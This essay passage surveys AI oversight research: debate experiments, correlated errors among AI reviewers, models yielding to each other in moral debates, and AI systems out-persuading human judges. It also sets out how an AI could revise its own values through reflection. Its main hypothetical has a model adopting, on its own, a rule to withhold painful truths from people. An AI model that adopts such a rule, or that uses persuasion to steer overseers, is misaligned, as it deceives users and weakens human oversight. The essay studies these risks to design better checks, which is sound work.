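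Debate between AI systems raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Having an opponent therefore seems to have mattered, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several people did better, at 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also describe the benefit as carrying over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test does not support that (p = 1.0).

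AI judges responded less predictably. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance. This is a problem for developers who want to automate the whole process to avoid the much higher cost of human judges.

People are also swayed by how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be more persuasive without changing the facts of the story. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent person. The true effect could plausibly be between 3 and 14 points.

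The study used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so rhetoric in general may matter less than its results suggest. But training a debater to win also selects for rhetoric that works on the judge, so these rewrites may be closer to what debate training would produce than an unselected sample would be.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued with people one to one. When people were initially unsure, the AI was as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. It was relatively less persuasive for false claims when people were already confident of the truth. Debate assumes that an opponent can expose a lie, not that a listener will notice one unaided, so these results don't refute that assumption on their own. The detective experiment is more worrying because an opponent was there to reply.

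Some judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step, somewhat as the two sides of a NASA dispute write a joint account. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did 2.8% and 3.7% worse. That comparison used only one pair of models. Models that work together may also agree on something false.

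### Reviewers that miss the same flaws

A debate can expose a flaw only if one of the debaters can find it. Two copies of the same model have the same training, so they may overlook the same flaws, and larger panels of copies have the same problem.

Suppose each of *n* reviewers misses a flaw with probability *p*. In a fraction *c* of cases they all succeed or all fail together, and in the rest they work independently. The probability that all of them miss the flaw is:

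*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

Here are the results when each reviewer misses 30% of flaws.

| Number of reviewers | No shared cases (*c* = 0) | One in ten (*c* = 0.1) | Half (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 15.1% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |

Two independent reviewers miss fewer flaws than 20 reviewers who share half their cases. Adding reviewers never lowers the miss rate below *cp*, so after the first few, an institution should spend its money on finding reviewers who differ from those it already has.

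In this simple model, *c* is also the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. For the panel of nine AI judges in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, that correlation was about 0.44. If each judge missed 30% of flaws, about 13% of flaws would get past all nine, compared with about one in 50,000 if their errors were independent. Real errors do not divide so neatly into shared and independent ones, but measurements show that different models often fail together.

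*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 language models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. Each of those questions had nine wrong options, yet on seven of the questions at least 36 models picked the same wrong option. Some shared failures may come from mistakes in the answer key, but an institution that used these models as reviewers would still have heard little or no objection to those seven answers.

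*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Some of the overlap has an obvious cause, such as one model being built from another. But two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing a critic from a different company therefore does not guarantee independence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also identifies similarity between models as a problem for oversight.

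*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on many of them the others outvoted a model that had the correct answer. Voting gives models in a correct minority no chance to explain their answers, which is an argument for letting models discuss the question first.

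### Models that give way to each other

Discussion helps only if the model with the right answer keeps it. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. Diversity may therefore help both by making it more likely that at least one judge is right and by making the others more likely to accept the right answer.

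*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) explains why groups of models often improve in the first few rounds of discussion and then stop improving or get worse. As the models read more of each other's answers, they all work from nearly the same text, and their answers become more correlated. A group of five then behaves more like a group of two or three. Collecting each model's answer before it sees the others' would at least preserve a record of the original disagreement.

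#### Moral dilemmas

Researchers can score debates about mathematics against an answer key, but moral questions don't have one. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied how debate affects models' verdicts on such questions. They took 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, choosing the ones that had most divided human commenters. Pairs of models debated each dilemma for up to four rounds, with instructions to prioritize the correct verdict over agreement.

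When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its mind.

| Debate | Share of dilemmas in which each model changed its first verdict |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The other models mostly moved towards GPT-4.1's most common opening verdict, that the other party was at fault and the person telling the story was not, so the final verdicts looked much like GPT-4.1's opening ones. GPT-4.1 began with that verdict in about 80% of cases, while Claude and Gemini did so in a little over half. Against GPT-4.1, Gemini most often changed from blaming the storyteller to blaming the other party, and Claude from blaming both to blaming only the other party.

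GPT-4.1 looked the most stubborn when it answered at the same time as its opponent, but it became the most compliant when it answered second. It agreed immediately in nearly 90% of cases when Claude went first, compared with only 40% for Claude when GPT-4.1 went first. Each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by about nine, but had almost no effect on Claude's. These results make it harder to believe that GPT-4.1 just had better arguments. Janis advised leaders to hold back their preferences at the start for a similar reason.

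Gemini's verdicts shifted even before it received any argument from an opponent. It found the storyteller not at fault in about 27% of cases when judging alone, but in about 51% of its opening verdicts when told it was going to debate. The solo judgments used a different prompt, so the expectation of a debate may not be the only cause. Still, an institution can't assume that a model's opening position in a debate matches the conclusion it would reach alone.

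When the models began a debate in disagreement and ended in agreement, their stated values also converged, with the overlap between the values each model cited rising by 30% to 60%. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal freedom and boundaries. Persuasion might explain this, or the models might have changed their verdicts first and then adopted reasons to match. The researchers ran each debate only once. The models they used are also now out of date, so current models may behave differently.

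When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to focus on convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts less often, and the share of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 that ended without agreement rose from 9.4% to 18.4%. An assigned objector may therefore need an explicit instruction to hold its position.

Groups of models can also drift towards a particular moral theory. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), six language models rated responses to moral dilemmas, first alone and then after discussion in groups of two or three. The groups were more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept breaking a moral duty to increase overall welfare. The researchers had instructed the groups to work towards a shared judgment, which may have contributed to the shift.

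Without an answer key, researchers can't tell whether such a shift is an improvement, but they can test whether it depends on something irrelevant by rerunning the debate with the speakers in a different order. In the three-way debates, over 70% of dilemmas ended with the storyteller judged not at fault when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

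## Could an assigned objector check an AI's reflection on its own values?

Value reflection is the process by which an agent examines its own values, reconciles those that conflict and revises them. An AI system might do this while working on a hard request, or because its developer asks it to. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, the models changed their verdicts on other people's conflicts one case at a time, but a model that revised one of its own values could change its verdict in every later case where that value matters.

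### A rule about painful truths

Suppose a model has learned to report every fault when it reviews computer code or a business plan, and to avoid upsetting people who are ill or grieving. Then a woman asks whether her father would have lived if she had taken him to hospital a day earlier, and from what she has described, he probably would have.

The model's two habits now lead to different answers, so it looks for a principle that covers both. It reasons that people want to hear about faults in their code because they can fix them, and infers that candour matters because it is useful. It concludes that it should withhold any painful truth the listener cannot act on.

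The rule covers far more than the bereaved woman's case, even though each step towards it sounds reasonable. A man with an incurable illness asks how long he has left, and the model gives a vague reply because he can't change the answer. He may have wanted to make a will or visit his son. A surgeon asks whether she caused a patient's death, and the model reassures her because that patient is beyond help, although an honest answer could still help her next patient.

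A good objector would raise these two cases before the model adopted the rule. They reveal a factual mistake, since the man and the surgeon could both have made use of the truth. A harder objection is that the bereaved woman may be entitled to an honest answer even if it does her no good, and facts about her situation can't settle whether she is.

### Values learned in separate settings

The example assumes that a model can hold two values without having worked out how they fit together. Shard theory gives a reason to expect this. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that are activated by particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, describes someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile,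 such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The person gradually develops a shard that favours friendship in similar situations.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the idea to AI systems that learn from rewards. It suggests that sophisticated shards may act as if they were negotiating with each other, which might explain why people's values change when they reflect on morality. On this account, the model's new rule is a compromise between being candid and sparing people distress. The compromise might depend on which influence was stronger at the time, and a conversation with a grieving woman would tend to favour sparing distress.

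Shard theory is still a hypothesis. In the post *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research on learning and found that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning. But ErisApprentice argued that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make human values less tied to particular settings.

Developers also try to teach general principles directly. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways. A model that has learned the reasons for its values may handle a new conflict better than one with only habits. It can also use those reasons to argue for a new rule, as the model in the example did when it reasoned about the purpose of candour.

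### No plainly right way to reflect

According to one popular view in philosophy, a person should value whatever they would value after ideal reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has long leaned towards this view, but he argues that it may not give a single answer, because somebody first has to decide what counts as ideal.

Full information is an obvious requirement, and it would correct the model's mistake about the dying man, but the model would still need a way to weigh honesty against distress. The order in which the model learned things might also matter, since it could end up with different values if it read about deceived patients before grieving families than if it read about the families first.

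The model could instead reflect in whatever way it already prefers, for instance by looking for simple rules. Carlsmith asks why a preference about procedure should overrule everything else an agent cares about. In the example, the model's preference for simple rules may have misled it.

Asking which procedure the model would choose after reflecting well is circular. Carlsmith points out that a bad process can easily pass this test, because someone who brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips could also make you approve of the brainwashing. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers come away thinking they have seen the truth, though they might have called the book brainwashing before they read it. A model's approval of its own new rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is an improvement.

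Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge on similar values, or that some vagueness might be tolerable. He thinks people can consult imagined wiser versions of themselves but still have to decide for themselves. If he is right, an objector cannot prove what the model should value, but it can still help by showing that the model got a fact wrong, that the rule conflicts with something the model still values, or that reflecting in a different order would have produced a different rule.

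### Three possible designs

The table applies the five questions to three ways of checking the model's rule. All three are proposals, and the last row gives the closest thing people have tried.

| | One model argues both sides | A second model objects | A human board must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the objector? | The developer or the model itself | The developer | The developer, unless an outside body does |
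| Must it object? | Only if told to | Yes, but it may concede points | No |
| What can it see? | Its own written reasoning | That reasoning, the cases behind it and answers to test questions | What the developer and the models provide |
| Must anyone answer? | Only the same model | Only if the rule has to wait for a reply | Yes, the model's side must satisfy the board |
| Does anyone learn who was right? | No | About the rule's effects, if someone keeps records | About its effects, if someone reports back |
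| Nearest thing tried | Copies of one model debating each other | AI critics of mathematics and code | Research ethics boards |

Checking with a single model takes the fewest resources. Its objections might well include the dying man. But the same model would also write the reply and judge whether the reply was good enough, much as the relator in a canonization cause weighs both sides alone.

A developer could show the model its own argument in a fresh conversation and attribute it to someone else. In experiments by Trouche and colleagues, people often rejected their own arguments when they did not recognize them as their own. A fresh conversation might have a similar effect on a model, but it would not remove mistakes that came from training.

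A second model could test the first model's new rule as well as comment on the reasoning behind it. It could run 200 invented conversations with a test copy that follows the rule, and might find that the copy withheld a prognosis from 30 patients who had a practical use for it. The first model would then have to narrow the rule or explain why those 30 answers were acceptable.

Tests like these also make an assigned objection harder to dismiss. Nemeth's experiments suggest that people respond less to a critic who is playing a role, and a decider might dismiss an AI objector because it was told to object. But anyone can rerun the 30 conversations, whatever they think of the objector's sincerity. No such test supports the objection that the bereaved woman is entitled to the truth, so a decider could still dismiss that one. The objector should also be free to report that it found nothing serious,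 as Noval thought a Promoter of the Faith could.

A human board would read the rule, the objections and the replies, then decide whether the model could adopt the rule. Carlsmith notes that any check could itself be mistaken, so someone can always ask for another. The board would end this series of checks because it has the authority to decide, even though it may be wrong. Embedded evaluators already have some of the access that board members would need, but the agreements reported so far do not give these evaluators a veto.

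The board's review could easily become a formality. Like the ethics boards that concentrated on consent forms, the board might polish the wording of the rule and neglect its effects. It would also have too much to read if a model revised its values in thousands of conversations, so the developer would have to decide which revisions needed approval. The board would probably be most useful for deciding a few specific problems that an AI objector had already found.

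### Judging without an answer key

A mathematics critic can learn from an answer key, but no answer key exists for the rule about painful truths. Irving and Askell (2019) described this problem for AI debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Debate would be most useful on questions with no other source of truth, but researchers cannot tell whether it worked on those questions. They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not, then moving towards questions about values.

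They expected debate to amplify a judge's existing abilities or biases. A capable judge would follow arguments too difficult for the judge to have invented, while a biased judge would reward debaters who appealed to that bias. They suggested looking for "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who predict world events better than many professionals. They presented the threshold between good and bad judges as an intuition that experiments should test.

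AI systems could not yet debate well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in all the roles. They had tried this informally with a game in which two people argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson acting as judge believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the confusion. The next time, they let the judge ask questions throughout. A board reviewing a model's values should be able to do the same.

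In 2019, Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists for it. Carro and colleagues have since tested human judges on debates between AI systems, but those debates covered scientific and technological topics with known answers.

For some questions, people know part of the right answer. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which researchers sent about 5,000 résumés in response to job advertisements, randomly giving the applicants white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The names affected how many replies the résumés got. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people agree that the name should not matter.

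An objector could test value reflection in the same way, by repeating the model's reasoning with a son in place of the daughter or with the cases in a different order. If the model reaches the candid rule in 16 of 20 runs when it reads about deceived patients first, but in only 5 of 20 when it reads about grieving families first, the board has good reason to distrust both results. Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can be consistently wrong.

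### Asking a model to criticize its constitution

Some developers ask models to criticize the documents that state their values. Anthropic published such a document for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Carlsmith, the philosopher who doubts that any way of reflecting is plainly right, is one of the two lead authors.

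This kind of feedback takes little effort to get and could be useful. If a constitution required both honesty and compassion, a model's feedback could show the writers that the bereaved woman's question brings the two into conflict, and they could address the case before training.

A Claude model assigned to criticize Anthropic's constitution would be criticizing a document it had learned from. Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to create training data and rank responses (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier version, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). A Claude model from that period would therefore judge the new version by standards it had partly learned from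 the old one.

Nickerson's ratio shows how much weight to give the model's answers. If training makes the model likely to approve a passage whether or not it is good, its approval is almost no evidence that the passage is good. An objection is more informative, unless training has also taught the model to produce a few criticisms whenever someone asks. Models from other companies may have different assumptions, but the tests of correlated errors show that they can share mistakes.

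Currier (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, quotes the preface, where Anthropic calls the constitution "the final authority on our vision for Claude." The company writes the document, trains the models that criticize it and decides which criticisms to accept. It has promised to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from its intentions. To judge the feedback as well, outsiders would need more than a credit in the list of authors. They would need to see what the models objected to, how the company replied and what it changed.

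### Judges and skilled persuaders

A human board also has to resist being talked into a bad rule. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

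| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

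In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly. When the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and delayed them by about 90 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. These restrictions cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims.

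This is a serious problem for a board that hears only from the model that wants to change its rule. The model could offer 37 reasons for withholding painful truths, and members might be impressed by the number without noticing which reasons were false. An AI objector could make as many claims on the other side, but Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric can sway people even when both sides speak. The board could limit the length of each argument and take time to check the facts. The limit should be looser than the one that sometimes hampered Google DeepMind's critic.

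The results may not transfer directly to a board. The participants had chosen to take part in online surveys, many of them in several sessions. In each conversation they heard from only one persuader. A board could call experts, confer and hear the other side, and its members would be responsible for the outcome.

The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. A board could therefore vote once, wait a few months and vote again before making a rule permanent. If members changed their minds, that would be a reason to reopen the question, though not proof that the first vote was wrong, since people may forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

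### A parliament of values

In the three designs, someone is found to attack an existing rule. A moral parliament gives each competing view its own advocates from the start. Bostrom (2009) offered an early version as "a kind of metaphor" for deciding what to do when unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea in more detail. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain before they vote.

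Newberry and Ord illustrate the idea with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives a 40% chance to the view that only human welfare counts, 30% to the view that vertebrates count too, 10% to the view that all animals count, and 20% to an absolute ban on eating pork. If she follows her most likely theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, because none of the delegates strongly objects to it. This is a small-scale version of Carlsmith's problem, because the method of combining her beliefs changes her dinner even though the beliefs stay the same.

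Suppose the model's parliament has 60 delegates for candour and 40 for sparing distress. In a majority vote, the candour delegates always win, so they have no reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should bargain as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. The candour delegates would then face a 40% chance of losing completely, so they might agree that the model should answer the bereaved woman truthfully but gently, and add that she could not have known at the time.

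Because an unpopular option could win the lottery, Newberry and Ord would have the option with the most votes win, while the delegates believe that the lottery decides. This works for imaginary delegates, but a developer who used real AI models as delegates would have to deceive them, and models trained on enough of these votes might learn what really decides the result.

Voting can also go round in circles. Suppose the delegates split into three equal groups over when to tell painful truths.

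| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Volunteer them | Tell if asked | Withhold them |
| B | Tell if asked | Withhold them | Volunteer them |
| C | Withhold them | Volunteer them | Tell if asked |

Two-thirds of the parliament prefer volunteering to telling only if asked, two-thirds prefer telling only if asked to withholding, and two-thirds prefer withholding to volunteering. If the parliament compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever decides the order of the comparisons can therefore choose the rule. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this kind of inconsistency is a major theoretical defect. Considering many decisions together reduces it but makes the bargaining too complicated to be of much practical help.

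A parliament still needs an outside check, because the model could give too many seats to the value it already favours, and no delegate would argue for a consideration the model left out. Researchers are still developing the theory. For example, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) analyse it with the mathematics of bargaining.

### Leaving room for better values

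An objector that always won would prevent the model from changing its values, including any that training got wrong. If the model learned to spare people distress only because the people rating its answers liked comforting ones, reflection could correct that fault. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that people's values improve as they meet new situations, and that efforts to align AI with those values should not cut off this learning.

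A developer can fix a few values and leave the others open to revision. Azar reports that Anthropic's constitution contains broader principles as well as hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. A permanent rule makes more sense when one mistake could be catastrophic than when an AI is deciding how to talk to a grieving daughter.

Irving and Askell suggest that in doubtful cases an AI system can usually do nothing and ask people to deliberate further. They admit this does not always work, because a driver whose brakes fail has to steer somewhere. The woman asking about her father also needs a reply, and she may take silence as a yes.

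The model could answer her as well as its existing values allow while its proposed rule waits for review. The board might then approve a narrower rule for a three-month trial and restore the old behaviour if the objector's predictions come true. A refusal could also expire, so that the model or its developer could try again with new evidence. Even with small trials, twenty minor revisions can add up to a change that nobody would have approved in one step, so the objector should compare each new rule with the model's original values as well as with the previous version.
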